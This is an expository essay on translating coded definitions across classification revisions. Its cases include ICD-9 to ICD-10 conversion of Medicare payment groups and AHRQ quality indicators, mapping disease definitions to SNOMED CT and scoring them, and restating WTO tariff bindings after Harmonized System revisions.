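Some payments changed because the new system merged old codes. The old codes distinguished an unspecified episode of major depression, which counted as a complication, from depression not otherwise classified, which did not. The new code F32.9 covers both. Because the second kind was ten times as common, the rewritten rules do not count F32.9 as a complication. About one in eleven patients with this code has a condition that the old rules would have counted, and the hospital is paid less for that patient if there is no other complication.

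The same thing happened with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a group of lung conditions. Under the old codes, a coder could record a flare-up of obstructive bronchitis as the main diagnosis and a flare-up of obstructive asthma as a complication. The new classification has one code for both. Mostly for this reason, 2,112 of the 135,624 stays grouped as this disease with a complication moved to the group without one. The weight of such a stay fell by about a quarter, from 0.9521 to 0.7072. It is unclear whether this defeated the purpose of the old rule, because the second code may have identified sicker patients or just been another name for the same flare-up.

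Other changes came from coding instructions. If a cancer patient was admitted only to treat anaemia caused by the cancer, coders used to record anaemia as the main diagnosis. Under the new instructions they record the cancer, which generally puts the patient in a group for which the hospital is paid more. The recorded diagnosis could therefore change even if the patient, the treatment and the available categories stayed the same, as happened when new instructions moved deaths from pneumonia to other causes.

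Some old concepts have no counterpart in the new codes. The old codes distinguished "malignant" hypertension, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, from other types, and the new ones do not. This omission caused two-thirds of the changes of group among patients with heart failure and a complication. When CMS converted the complication lists, 98 of 5,019 old codes contained concepts that the new codes had discontinued. The old procedure code for an autopsy has no reasonable translation either, according to CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings*.

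Translating new codes back to old ones doesn't help in such cases. A payer could keep its old rule that malignant hypertension counts as a complication, but the rule would never trigger a payment, because no incoming claim would be translated to that diagnosis. To find such rules, CMS suggests sorting the map by old code and looking for codes that the payer's rules use but that no new code translates to.

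The opposite gap is easier to handle. The map has no translation for 73 new diagnosis codes, including ten for a patient's blood alcohol level. CMS says a payer can safely ignore them because the old rules could never have used them. That is true if the aim is to reproduce old payments, but a payer who wanted to use the new information would have to change the rules.

### Quality indicators in two versions

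The standard for converting Medicare's payment groups was obvious, since hospitals wanted to be paid about the same as before. It was less clear what to preserve when converting measures of hospital quality. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains 101 indicators, such as the rate of hip fractures after surgery. Hospitals use them to find problems, public bodies publish them, and some insurers base payments on them.

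*Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators* (Utter, Cox and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agency converted its indicators to the new diagnosis codes. The indicators use 212 sets of codes, each standing for a clinical concept such as "hip fracture". Researchers ran every set through the General Equivalence Mappings, and 77 clinicians and coding experts reviewed the results. The hip fracture set grew from 18 old codes to 216 new ones.

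The reviewers changed the automatic result for more than half of the sets (115 in the abstract, 118 in the text). Some of the automatic additions were plainly wrong, such as codes for the wrong sex, or codes for adult conditions in an indicator about children.

Other changes depended on what the indicator was for, so the agency made two versions. The *legacy* version stays as close as possible to the old indicator and suits following a trend across the change of codes. The *enhanced* version uses the new detail to measure the original concept more accurately. The two differ in 46 sets of codes, which affect 67 of the 101 indicators. Utter and colleagues expected most, but not all, of the differences to have little effect on the results.

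The indicator for respiratory failure after surgery counts patients who needed a ventilator. One old code covered ventilation of unspecified duration, and the old indicator had to include it. All the new codes give a duration, so the enhanced version leaves out patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator. This exclusion fits the indicator's purpose well if short periods of ventilation are less likely to indicate respiratory failure.

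The asthma indicators are more debatable. They belong to a set used to track hospital admissions that better care outside hospital might have prevented. The enhanced version excludes mild asthma, and Utter and colleagues expected this to reduce the rate appreciably. The indicators may have been meant to capture serious attacks, but someone with mild asthma who ends up in hospital is arguably the kind of patient whose admission could have been prevented.

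The old indicator for hip fractures after surgery excluded fractures that coders attributed to diseased bone, so the automatic mapping left out the new codes for fractures due to osteoporosis. But guidance for the new system suggested that coders might often use these codes for hip fractures that happened in hospital, which the indicator is meant to count. The agency therefore added the codes to the enhanced version. That version may match the old set of patients better than the legacy version does, although the legacy version is closer to the old definition.

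The reviewers set aside another group of proposals that would have required rethinking how the original indicators worked. The conversion still led them to clarify or reinterpret the old definition in 13 cases. People who had used an indicator for years had not needed to decide exactly what it covered until they had to express it in the new codes.

### Three indicators that resisted conversion

Five sets of codes, which affected 22 indicators, had no straightforward conversion. Several old indicators depended on the reason for a procedure, but the new procedure codes describe only what a surgeon did and to which part of the body.

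One quality measure counts patients whose abdominal wound reopened after surgery. It used a single old procedure code, "reclosure of postoperative disruption of abdominal wall". That code mapped to new codes for closing the abdominal wall, but those would also have counted patients whose surgeons closed it for other reasons. The old code combined two facts that are now recorded separately, so the new version of the measure looks for both a diagnosis that the wound had reopened and a later operation to close the abdominal wall.

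Another indicator counts incidental appendectomies, in which a surgeon removes the appendix during an operation done for another reason. The new codes don't distinguish these from ordinary appendectomies. The agency decided to count an appendectomy as incidental if the patient has no diagnosis of appendicitis and did not have another operation that normally includes removing the appendix, such as removal of the right side of the colon. Because this rule relies on the absence of codes, it is less reliable than the test for reopened wounds. If a coder forgets to record appendicitis, a necessary appendectomy could be counted as incidental.

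Three indicators of how often women give birth by caesarean, or vaginally after an earlier caesarean, exclude breech deliveries, in which the baby comes out bottom or feet first. The new procedure codes no longer identify these births. There are diagnosis codes for a baby in the breech position, but such a baby is not always delivered breech, since a doctor may turn it first. Excluding everyone with the diagnosis would remove too many births, while excluding nobody would include births the indicators were supposed to leave out, and Utter and colleagues found no remedy for this problem.

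The three cases differ in how much of the old concept someone can reconstruct from the rest of the record. The mappings can't show this, because they match codes one at a time, or in fixed combinations, regardless of what an indicator is meant to measure. To find the substitute for wound reopening, someone had to know that the indicator was about a surgical complication.

### Declaring what a conversion was meant to preserve

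The National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of healthcare quality, required the people responsible for each measure to state what they were trying to do. Its *ICD-10-CM/PCS Coding Maintenance Operational Guidance* (2010) had already advised that anyone who used the added detail in the new codes would need to re-examine the measure's purpose.

From April 2013, National Quality Forum's *Inclusion of ICD-10 Codes in Measures Using ICD-9 Codes* required one of three statements with each converted measure:

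1. The goal was to convert the measure to the new codes, "fully consistent with the intent of the original measure".
2. The goal was to use the more specific codes to form a new version, "but fully consistent with the original intent".
3. "The intent of the measure has changed."

AHRQ (2013) quotes the Forum's guidance that a measure revised under the third statement counts as new and that the original becomes a candidate for retirement. AHRQ's legacy indicators correspond to the first statement and its enhanced indicators to the second.

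This is useful because it makes it harder to change a measure's purpose and call the change clerical. The people converting a measure also had to list the old and new codes, describe their process and name any experts who had helped, so outsiders could check their choices. But more than one translation can fit the same statement. The agency described both of its versions as consistent with the original intent, although they can give noticeably different asthma rates. To know which is more faithful, someone would have to decide whether the original measure was meant to count mild asthma.

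Under the Forum's guidance, developers were also supposed to check, where possible, how far the old and new definitions picked out the same patients and whether they gave similar rates. The Forum defined a material change as one that altered the ranking of the hospitals or other providers being compared. This is a sensible test for a measure that compares hospitals, since a change that raises every hospital's rate equally may do no harm. It would be a poor test for a payment rule with fixed prices, because every hospital could keep its rank and still lose money.

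### After October 2015

Evidence for such checks was slow to arrive. In 2013 the agency expected to test its indicators on double-coded records within a year. Utter and colleagues report that large double-coded datasets "were never made available to researchers and measure developers", so people tested the indicators on small local or regional ones. In 2018 they wrote that little was known about the validity or reliability of the converted indicators. They expected trends across the change to be continuous for some indicators but not for others.

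Once hospitals began using the new codes, the agency found a problem it had overlooked. Six of its patient safety indicators apply only to patients in surgical payment groups. Whether a stay is surgical usually depends on CMS's list of major operating-room procedures, and that list was inconsistent between the old and new codes. An indicator could therefore change even if the agency had converted all its own codes perfectly. CMS revised the list, and the agency decided not to rely on it entirely in future.

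CMS had planned from the start to reproduce the old payment groups first and improve them only after it had enough real records in the new codes. Mills and colleagues explain that the old codes for most procedures did not record whether a surgeon had made a large incision or worked through a small puncture, so one price covered both. The new codes do record this, but before 2015 nobody had the data to price each separately. Splitting the groups immediately would have required guessing the prices. Reproducing the old groups first also made it easier to tell which changes in payment came from the new codes and which came from a later decision about what Medicare should pay for.

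The agency kept its indicators in both sets of codes for version 6.0, released in 2016, and planned to use only the new codes from version 7.0.

In one case, the committee that maintains the new codes changed them to suit the indicators. The old classification had separate codes for bleeding after an operation and for a haematoma, a pool of blood in the tissue. The first official release of the new codes merged the two. Clinicians and people who monitored hospital quality asked for the distinction back, and the committee restored it for the following year. Records from the first year still combine the two.

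## Definitions of disease translated by machine and by experts

Medical researchers who work from hospital records usually define a disease as a list of codes. A study of Crohn's disease, for example, might count everyone whose records contain the ICD-9 codes 555, 555.0, 555.1, 555.2 or 555.9. That list misses patients diagnosed after American hospitals switched to ICD-10, so someone has to translate it. Researchers who wrote such lists often also described what they wanted to capture. Others can use that description to build a reference answer and count how often a translation differs from it.

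### Counting what the codes lose

*The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (Boyd and colleagues, 2013) sorted the official mappings between old and new diagnosis codes into five types. A code could have an identical counterpart, split into several, merge with others, have no counterpart, or be "convoluted", meaning that it belonged to a group of old and new codes whose links differed depending on the direction of translation. Convoluted mappings made up 36 percent of the total, ranging from 5 percent in haematology to 60 percent in obstetrics and injuries. In bills from 24,008 emergency department visits, convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27 percent of the costs.

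Counts like these depend on the direction of the mapping. Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, mapped 29,172 American ICD-10 codes to ICD-11. About 85 percent had exactly one counterpart, 12 percent had several and 3 percent had none. But a code with one counterpart can still lose information. For example, whooping cough with pneumonia and whooping cough without pneumonia map to the same ICD-11 code, so the distinction between them is lost.

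A count of types also treats a code with two possible translations like a code with two hundred. *Entropy*, the measure of uncertainty behind the "bits" in the theorem about natural latents, distinguishes them. If the possible translations of a code have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The old diabetes code 250.40, for example, has three possible translations. If they are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If one covers 80 percent of patients and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.92 bits. The entropy is the information a coder has to add to choose the right new code. In a merge, the uncertainty is about which old code the new one replaced. If two equally common old codes merge into one, the translation loses one bit.

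In *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, Niyirora (2021) calculated this for the whole American transition, treating all valid translations of a code as equally likely.

| | Old to new | New to old |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.30 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Procedure codes | 3.03 bits | 0.25 bits |

Translating an old procedure code into a new one required, on average, about three bits of extra information, as much as choosing among eight equally likely options. One old code had nearly 12,000 valid translations. By this measure, the new codes added much more information than they removed. But the measure gives the same weight to whether a fracture was on the left or the right as to whether diabetes was type 1 or type 2, and most researchers would rather lose the first. The averages also count rare codes as much as common ones, so Niyirora recommends weighting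 codes by how often a hospital uses them.

### Scoring a translated list

Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues (2022), in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, converted British definitions of disease from Read codes to SNOMED CT. Family doctors had used Read codes since 1985, while SNOMED CT is a detailed clinical vocabulary arranged as a hierarchy. The old Read code list for bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways, corresponds to five SNOMED CT concepts. The simplest translation, "bronchiectasis and all its subtypes", covers those five but also includes Kartagener syndrome, a rare inherited disorder.

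*Precision* is the share of selected items that are correct, here 5/6, or 0.83. *Recall* is the share of correct items that were selected, here 5/5, or 1. The *F-score* combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.91. Choosing the broader concept "disorder of bronchus" would keep recall at 1, but precision would fall to 0.05 and the F-score to 0.1.

Including Kartagener syndrome is scored as a mistake because it was not on the old list. That is right if the people who wrote the list excluded it on purpose, but they may not have thought of it.

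Fung, Richesson and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition*, used the General Equivalence Mappings to translate 32 lists of codes from clinical trials in four ways. The simplest method, looking up each old code in the old-to-new table, had the lowest F-score. Using the tables in both directions improved both precision and recall, giving an F-score of 0.67. Two broader methods that followed the links further found more of the right codes but also more wrong ones, and scored 0.62 and 0.60. The differences among these last three methods were not statistically significant.

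An F-score of 0.67 can mean that a third of the selected codes are wrong and a third of the right ones are missing, or that none are missing but half of the selected codes are wrong. A researcher who plans to read every patient's chart afterwards would much prefer the second case, because reading the charts would rule out wrongly included patients but would not find the missing ones. Fung and colleagues therefore say that the best method depends on the use, and that all four need some human checking.

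### One list with two purposes

Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, counted patients instead of codes, because a wrong code does little harm if few patients have it in their records. They compared a manual translation of nine published ICD-9 definitions with several automatic ones, using a New York hospital database of more than five million patients whose diagnoses they had converted to SNOMED CT.

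The study used two reference answers. The first was the set of patients that the original list found in the original ICD-9 records, which tests whether a translation picks out the same cases. For the second, the researchers read each definition's description and went through the old and new codes one by one, deciding which fit its intended meaning. This comes closer to testing whether a translation preserves that meaning.

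The hand translation had an error of at most 0.26 percent against the reference based on intent, counting patients wrongly included or missed as a share of the true cases. Automatic methods had errors of up to about 10 percent, with one outlier above 250 percent for rheumatoid arthritis. In that case, a method that included every subtype of every translated concept wrongly added 25,151 patients to the 9,793 true cases.

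Two of the nine definitions were for heart failure, and both consisted of the same codes from the old system, 428 and everything under it. One was used to find people who had heart failure, so it needed to avoid false cases, while the other was used to exclude people who might have it, so it needed to avoid missing anyone.

| | Direct translation | Translation with all subtypes | Translation by hand |
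|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, to find patients | no errors | 1,332 wrongly added | no errors |
| Heart failure, to exclude patients | 1,332 missed | no errors | no errors |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 25 missed | 25,151 wrongly added | 25 missed |

Each automatic method makes no errors on one heart failure definition and is wrong by 1,332 patients on the other. No rule that uses only the codes could get both right, because the two definitions list identical codes. The experts could get both right because they had read what each list was for.

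They also added old codes outside 428 to the exclusion list because these codes indicated heart failure and they thought the original authors had missed them. The test measures errors against the old list, so some of the errors it counts are corrections to that list.

Merges caused nearly all the errors that remained in the hand translations. The original definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder includes a general code for childhood attention deficit disorder but excludes the code for attention deficit "without mention of hyperactivity". Both codes became one SNOMED CT concept. The experts left this concept out, reasoning that hospitals seldom use the general code because they can't bill for it. Their translation missed 19 patients, while the direct translation kept the concept and wrongly added 1,359. The same problem arises in ICD-10, where a code for attention deficit with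 hyperactivity and the code for attention deficit without it both translate to a single new code.

The figure of 0.26 percent is impressive, but the same people built the reference based on intent and made the hand translation, merging the two jobs into one. The figure therefore measures how well SNOMED CT can express their reading of a definition, and doesn't show whether other experts would have read it the same way. It is also small compared with other errors in the data. Hripcsak and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 percent of diagnosis codes are wrong to begin with.

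The old list, left untranslated, missed at most 2.2 percent of patients, fewer than some automatic translations got wrong. The share was this low because the database held about 30 years of old codes and less than three years of new ones. The untranslated list will miss a larger share as new codes accumulate.

Translating a definition by hand took between an hour and two days. To translate 276 British definitions more quickly, Elkheder and colleagues had a program propose the best-fitting concepts and clinicians choose among them. A single concept and its subtypes could represent 257 of the definitions, but the F-score for the patients selected exceeded 0.9 for only 135. Adding more codes did not always improve a definition. For diabetes, a thorough keyword search found 8 percent more patients than the simple hierarchy did, but most of the extra patients had a code for diabetes screening,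 and some of them may have tested negative.

### When the total stays the same

Definitions of disease are often parts of a larger measure, which can still work even if one of them changes. The Charlson index adds up points for 17 serious conditions to predict whether a patient will die within a year. Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, translated the index's ICD lists into SNOMED CT, translated the result back, and asked clinical experts to review every original code that was missing. About 13 percent of the ICD codes remained inconsistent between the two versions, mostly because of merges. But the average score among Medicaid patients in 2013 rose only from 3.6 to 3.75, and the index predicted deaths as well as before.

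But the number of those patients counted as having dementia rose from 26,351 to 36,021, or 37 percent. This passed the study's test for a negligible difference, which compares the gap with the variation among all patients and so is lenient for conditions that few of them have. The translation preserved what matters for predicting deaths with the index, but using its dementia list to count people with dementia would give a very different total.

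The experts kept some of the additions on purpose. Of 560 inconsistencies due to merges, they judged 213 clinically relevant and called them a gain in information, so they were improving the old definition as well as translating it.

Without such a review, scores can change more. When Nikiema and colleagues converted hospital records to ICD-11, the average Charlson score rose from 1.78 to 1.92 for patients with ICD-10 records and from 1.37 to 1.63 for those with ICD-9 records, although no patient had become sicker.

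### Starting from words, or from broader groups

Translators can also skip the old codes and start from the written definition. *CodeMapper* (Becker, Avillach and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that finds medical concepts in a definition's text and looks up their codes in several vocabularies. By itself, the program found about a quarter of the codes on researchers' handmade lists, with a precision of 0.42. After three rounds of adding broader and narrower concepts, recall rose to 0.953 and precision to 0.616.

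For those later figures, Becker and colleagues simulated a user who always knows which suggestions are relevant by checking each suggested concept against the reference list. Somebody who knew the answer could therefore find the right codes, but a real user would probably do worse. The low starting figure shows that a short description of a disease, read literally, leaves out most of what its writers would accept as an example.

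Genetics researchers often combine related diagnoses into broader groups called Phecodes so that a study has enough patients in each. In *Lost in transformation*, Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026) examined 585 kidney-related ICD codes. Three kidney specialists judged from the labels alone whether each translation kept the original meaning.

| | Codes with a translation | Translations rated good | Good translations as a share of all 585 codes |
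|---|---|---|---|
| Phecodes | 558 | 120 | 21% |
| SNOMED CT | 202 | 200 | 34% |

The specialists rated 39 percent of the Phecode translations poor and none of the SNOMED CT ones. SNOMED CT preserved more diagnoses in total, but the crosswalk covered only about a third of them, so a researcher who used it would have to do without the rest.

Merging seems to be part of the reason for the poor ratings. When a Phecode combined ten or more ICD codes, only 6 percent of translations were good. But merging can't be the whole explanation, because 60 percent of translations were poor even when a Phecode had just one ICD code, though there were only 20 such translations. A category can be too vague for a diagnosis even if it doesn't combine several others. The link between merging and lower ratings also became uncertain once the analysis allowed for codes in the same Phecode having related ratings.

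### Breaks in the disease counts

All these tests take the recorded diagnoses as given. Mainor, Morden and colleagues, in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, looked instead for sudden changes in the number of Medicare patients with common diagnoses when hospitals switched codes in October 2015. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9 percent for cardiac arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9 percent for psychoses, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019).

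Neither condition is likely to have changed that much in a few weeks. The cause could be a bad translation of the list, mistakes by coders who were new to the system, or a difference in what the new codes cover. Kusnoor and colleagues found that studies had generally not established which of these was responsible. But in a sample of a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, the counts for most of 34 chronic conditions were steady across the change, although Alzheimer's disease became more common in the records and HIV less common.

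These breaks are many times larger than the 0.26 percent error in New York, but the two findings are compatible because even a perfectly translated list produces a jump if coders describe the same patient differently under the new system. Double coding would help to separate the causes.

Definitions can also change after they are translated, even if nobody edits them. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 definitions in a shared library built on SNOMED CT and found that updates to the underlying vocabulary and its mappings had altered 343 of them.

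### Language models as translators

The official mappings between ICD-9 and ICD-10 took three years to make by hand, according to *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system*, which is a good reason to automate the next set. One approach uses a language model to turn each code's description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then matches each old code to the new codes with the nearest embeddings.

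*Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) reports that a program that accepts only very close matches makes few mistakes but leaves many conditions for people to match. The paper's method looks for matches only between equivalent chapters of the two classifications. This rules out many implausible matches, but it could miss conditions that have moved to a different chapter. Stroke, for example, is listed under diseases of the circulatory system in ICD-10 but under diseases of the nervous system in ICD-11.

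Generative models can judge candidate matches found by another method. In *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2025), researchers translated ICD-10 codes into two vocabularies used for research on rare and inherited diseases. Existing cross-references gave no candidates for 31 percent of the codes and an average of about ten for each of the rest. A language model then approved or rejected the candidates, and the researchers compared its decisions with a human expert's on random samples of 728 and 915. This comparison measures only precision. It doesn't cover the 31 percent of codes without candidates, because neither the model nor the expert could approve a match that was never proposed.

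*Large language models as medical code selectors*, from early 2026, tested 33 models on a simpler task. For each of 437 clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, the models were given the phrase and the results of a search through more than 73,000 labelled concepts, and had to choose the matching code from a classification for family doctors. Without special training, 28 models had F-scores above 0.8, and ten of those exceeded 0.85. Improving the search could raise scores by up to four points. The best performers included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both companies have since replaced these with stronger models.

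These scores are higher than the 0.67 that Fung and colleagues got from crosswalk tables, but the tasks are too different to compare. Matching a phrase to a code requires knowing what the phrase means, while translating a list can also require knowing why the list omits something. For the two heart failure lists, the codes did not contain that information. A language model could read the accompanying descriptions as the experts did, but that was not part of the tests described here.

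### Whose reading of the definition?

A reference made by experts shows whether a translation matches their reading of the authors' intent. Unlike a comparison of old and new cases, it can test the handling of codes that didn't exist when the authors wrote. But experts have to decide which doubtful codes to include, and they don't always follow the same principle. Hripcsak and colleagues added codes to two definitions because they believed the authors had overlooked them. For rheumatoid arthritis, they thought two of the codes didn't belong on the list but kept them because the authors had included them.

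References can also be incomplete, and a relevant code missing from the reference counts as an error until someone reviews it. *Phecoder*, a program that ranks ICD codes by how closely they match a description, was first scored against an established set of definitions. Clinicians then looked through its suggestions for six neuropsychiatric conditions for relevant codes that the established set had missed.

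Disagreement between experts is harder to deal with than omission. Suppose one expert lists ten codes and another lists the same ten plus five for milder forms of the disease. A translation that reproduces the first expert's list exactly has an F-score of 1 against that expert. Against the second, its precision is 1 and its recall is 10/15, so its F-score is 0.8. Averaging the experts' opinions doesn't resolve the disagreement. Nestor and colleagues used the median of three ratings, which is "fair" both when all three specialists say "fair" and when one says "good", one "fair" and one "poor". To interpret a language model's score of 0.85, one would want to know a second expert's score against the same answers.

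## Tariff promises when the list of goods is revised

Governments that disagree about tariffs usually profit from one answer, which is seldom true of experts who disagree about the definition of a disease. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise each other that their import duties on particular goods will not exceed certain rates. Such a promise is called a *binding*. A member that has bound its duty on roses at 10 percent may charge up to that rate, but has to compensate the countries affected if it wants to charge more.

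Members record their bindings in long schedules that identify goods by the codes of the Harmonized System, a classification maintained by the World Customs Organization (WCO). The codes help prevent misunderstandings. In *The Administration of the Vocabulary of International Trade*, Feichtner gives the example of two countries that bargain over "chocolate" when only one thinks this includes white chocolate. The Harmonized System classifies white chocolate as sugar confectionery, which settles the question.

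The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every country, and each country can add further digits to make finer distinctions. But the WCO revises the six-digit codes every few years. According to *The Harmonized System* (Yu, 2008), the revisions of 1996, 2002 and 2007 affected 10, 8 and 15 percent of these codes. After each revision, members have to restate their tariff promises in the new codes, and a mistake can cost somebody money.

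### What the 1983 rules protect

Governments agreed on the basic rules in July 1983, when they were preparing to adopt the Harmonized System for the first time. They did this under GATT, the trade agreement on which the WTO was later built. The main principle in GATT (1983) is that existing bindings "should be maintained unchanged". A government may alter a binding only if keeping it would make the national tariff unduly complex, and the change should not raise the duty significantly or arbitrarily.

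Splitting a line causes no difficulty under these rules, because every new line inherits the old rate. If a conversion leaves the value of the promises intact, the government can use a simple correction procedure called rectification. But if the conversion merges lines with different rates, or a bound line with an unbound one, the government will often have to renegotiate with the countries that have a stake in the old promise. A country with a substantial interest can also object that a supposed correction has reduced the value of a promise, and ask the government to restore that value.

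To let others check the work, each government had to supply tables matching the old list to the new one and the new list to the old. For each rate that changed, it also had to show how it arrived at the new rate and the amount of trade involved over the last three years. The WTO's *Procedure for the Introduction of Harmonized System 2017 Changes to Schedules* (2016) still cites the 1983 decision.

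### Four ways to merge two rates

If a government can't avoid merging lines, the 1983 decision suggests four ways to choose the new rate. Suppose a country has bound its duty on wooden spoons at 4 percent and on wooden bowls at 20 percent. It imports $30 million of spoons from one country and $70 million of bowls from another, and it charges the maximum on both. Then a revision merges spoons and bowls into "wooden kitchenware". If imports stay the same, the results are as follows, with duties in millions of dollars:

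| Rule | New rate | Duty on spoons | Duty on bowls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | 4% and 20% | 1.20 | 14.00 | 15.20 |
| Lowest earlier rate | 4% | 1.20 | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| Rate of the line with most trade | 20% | 6.00 | 14.00 | 20.00 |
| Trade-weighted average | 15.2% | 4.56 | 10.64 | 15.20 |
| Simple average | 12% | 3.60 | 8.40 | 12.00 |

The lowest rate is best for the bowl exporters, whose goods face $11.2 million less in duty. The importing government loses that revenue, and its own bowl makers lose most of their protection. Using the rate of the line with the most trade raises an extra $4.8 million for the government, all of it from spoons. If spoons had been the larger import, the same rule would have produced a rate of 4 percent.

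The trade-weighted average keeps total revenue the same but shifts $3.36 million of duty from bowls to spoons, so spoon exporters are worse off even though the average is unchanged. The simple average, which the 1983 decision allows only when reasonably accurate trade figures are unavailable, also raises the duty on spoons, though by less.

Only the lowest rate keeps both promises. A binding is a ceiling, so a government can always charge less without breaking its promise. A payment rule can't be changed safely in either direction, since paying less hurts the hospital and paying more hurts the insurer. Charging the lowest rate can still be expensive for the government, which gets nothing in return for the lower duty on bowls.

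The trade-weighted average is also biased downward, because high duties discourage imports and so receive little weight. Suppose the duty on bowls had been 100 percent, and the country therefore imported only $1 million of bowls and $99 million of spoons. The weighted average would be just under 5 percent, and the government would lose nearly all its protection for bowls because the old duty had kept bowl imports so low.

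None of these rules covers every case. An unbound line has no maximum rate to put into an average, and Yu points out that some bindings are not percentages. Schedules also record *initial negotiating rights*, which belong to the country that originally bargained for a concession and cannot be averaged. In one of Yu's examples, the 2002 revision merged rabbit, beaver and musk-rat furs into "other furskins". Only the United States held rights on rabbit and beaver, while Canada and the United States both held them on musk-rat. The converted schedule kept separate lines within the new code to record which country held rights on which fur.

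### Keeping the old lines inside the new codes

Creating extra national lines in this way avoids choosing a rate. The drawback is complexity, as another of Yu's examples shows. A country had three bindings under the 1996 codes: 10 percent on pure-bred breeding horses, 20 percent on other horses, and 5 percent on asses, mules and hinnies. The 2002 revision reduced these three codes to two, "pure-bred breeding animals" and "other", because there was so little trade in asses and mules. Some asses are pure-bred breeding animals and some are not, so each new code covered animals with two different rates. To keep every promise, the country would need four lines instead of three, because it would have to separate horses from the other animals under both new codes, a distinction the WCO had tried to remove.

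Members at first did these conversions themselves, and many fell behind. Only 35 submitted the changes required for the 2002 revision under the original procedure. In 2005, members gave much of the work to the WTO's Secretariat, its permanent staff. For each new code, a computer program collects all the old lines that might belong there. If the lines carry identical promises, the program combines them. Otherwise, tariff experts review the lines by hand and decide which goods belong under which code. By the end of 2007, the Secretariat had converted 80 schedules.

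The Secretariat chose to leave every promise unchanged, even when this produced absurdly detailed lines for goods that nobody traded. Averaging the rates would have been simpler, but any change in a rate gives some member a reason to object, and Yu reports that such objections helped to stall the earlier conversions. Renegotiation is slow, and the WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations under Article XXVIII* (2026) counts only 58 renegotiations, for any reason, since the organization began.

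Software may make some of the manual work unnecessary. In *Beyond six digits*, Bayona (2025) tested programs that match old and new tariff lines by their descriptions. Matching by language-model embeddings generally worked better than matching by shared words, although word matching sometimes did better for highly technical tariffs. Such a program could find the line where a product now belongs, but people would still have to decide who should lose out when lines are merged.

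### Families of codes

Economists who study trade over many years have a different problem, because when a country's exports move from an old code to a new one, it can look as if the country stopped selling one product and started selling another. *Concording U.S. Harmonized System Codes over Time* (Pierce and Schott, 2012) solves this by grouping linked codes into families and giving each family a single artificial code for the whole period. If code *a* splits into *b* and *c*, and *c* later merges with *d*, all four belong to one family.

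Grouping the codes into families removes most of the apparent exports of new products. Under the original codes, 1996 exports of products that the United States had not exported in 1995 were worth 18.6 percent of total 1995 exports. With the codes grouped into families, the figure was 0.2 percent.

The method loses a good deal of detail. For a comparison of 1989 with 2004, it reduced the 16,836 import codes in use in 2004 to 12,534, a loss of about a quarter, and the 8,859 export codes to 7,157, about a fifth. The codes merged into families covered 59 percent of the value of imports in 2004 and 43 percent of the value of exports.

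Families can also lose distinctions that the current codes make. In 2002, waste oils received their own codes after years of being grouped with the fresh oils they most resembled. A family that covers both periods has to combine waste and fresh oil, so it doesn't show the trade in waste oil separately even after 2002. Longer periods generally make this worse, because each revision can add more links. Pierce and Schott therefore suggest using a shorter period for some analyses.

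A government could not easily state its tariff promises in families, because lines with different rates would end up in the same family and the government would have to apply one of the four merging rules to all of them at once. Economists can use families because they can give up detail without taking anything from an exporter.

### Promises made in words

Some trade agreements rely on descriptions as well as codes. The Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft removes duties on a long list of parts, including plastic tubes, but only if they are for use in civil aircraft or flight trainers. Yu reports that converting this list was fairly easy. When a code changed, the Secretariat substituted the new one, and the coverage stayed the same because the condition about use did not depend on the code.

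The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which abolished duties on computers and many related products, was harder to convert. Negotiators defined some products by code. For others they could agree on a description but not on a code, so they promised to remove duties on them "wherever they are classified". The 2007 revision then introduced five codes for machines that make semiconductors and flat screens, but these codes also included a few machines that the agreement did not cover. An exact conversion would have had to exclude those machines. Yu suggested that the participants might do better to accept some unimportant additions to the agreement's coverage in exchange for a clearer list.

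A tariff promise stated in words survives a change of codes, but it depends on everyone continuing to agree about what the words cover. That agreement ended as electronic devices took on more functions.

### Computer monitors that also show films

In 2008 the United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a WTO case against the European Union for charging duties of up to 14 percent on devices they thought it had promised to admit duty-free. Conconi and Howse's *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* describes the dispute, which concerned flat-panel computer monitors, set-top boxes with a communication function, and office machines that combine functions such as printing and scanning.

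Each product had features that made it hard to classify. The duty-free list included flat panel display devices "for" products covered by the agreement, such as computers. But many newer monitors could also show pictures from other sources, such as DVD players, and the EU taxed these as video monitors. The list described a set-top box as a device "incorporating a modem for gaining access to the Internet". The parties disagreed about whether a box that connected through Ethernet or a wireless network contained a modem, and whether a box with additional features was still a set-top box. An office machine could count as a computer printer or a fax machine, which were duty-free, or as a type of photocopier, which was not.

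The parties also disagreed about how the promise in words related to the codes. The EU's schedule promised duty-free treatment for the products described "wherever the product is classified", but only "to the extent not specifically provided for in this Schedule". The EU had listed particular codes next to the descriptions, and it argued that this used up the general promise, so that it could tax a product under any other code. In its *Second Written Submission of the United States of America* (2009), the US trade representative's office rejected the idea that other provisions had "exhausted" the promise.

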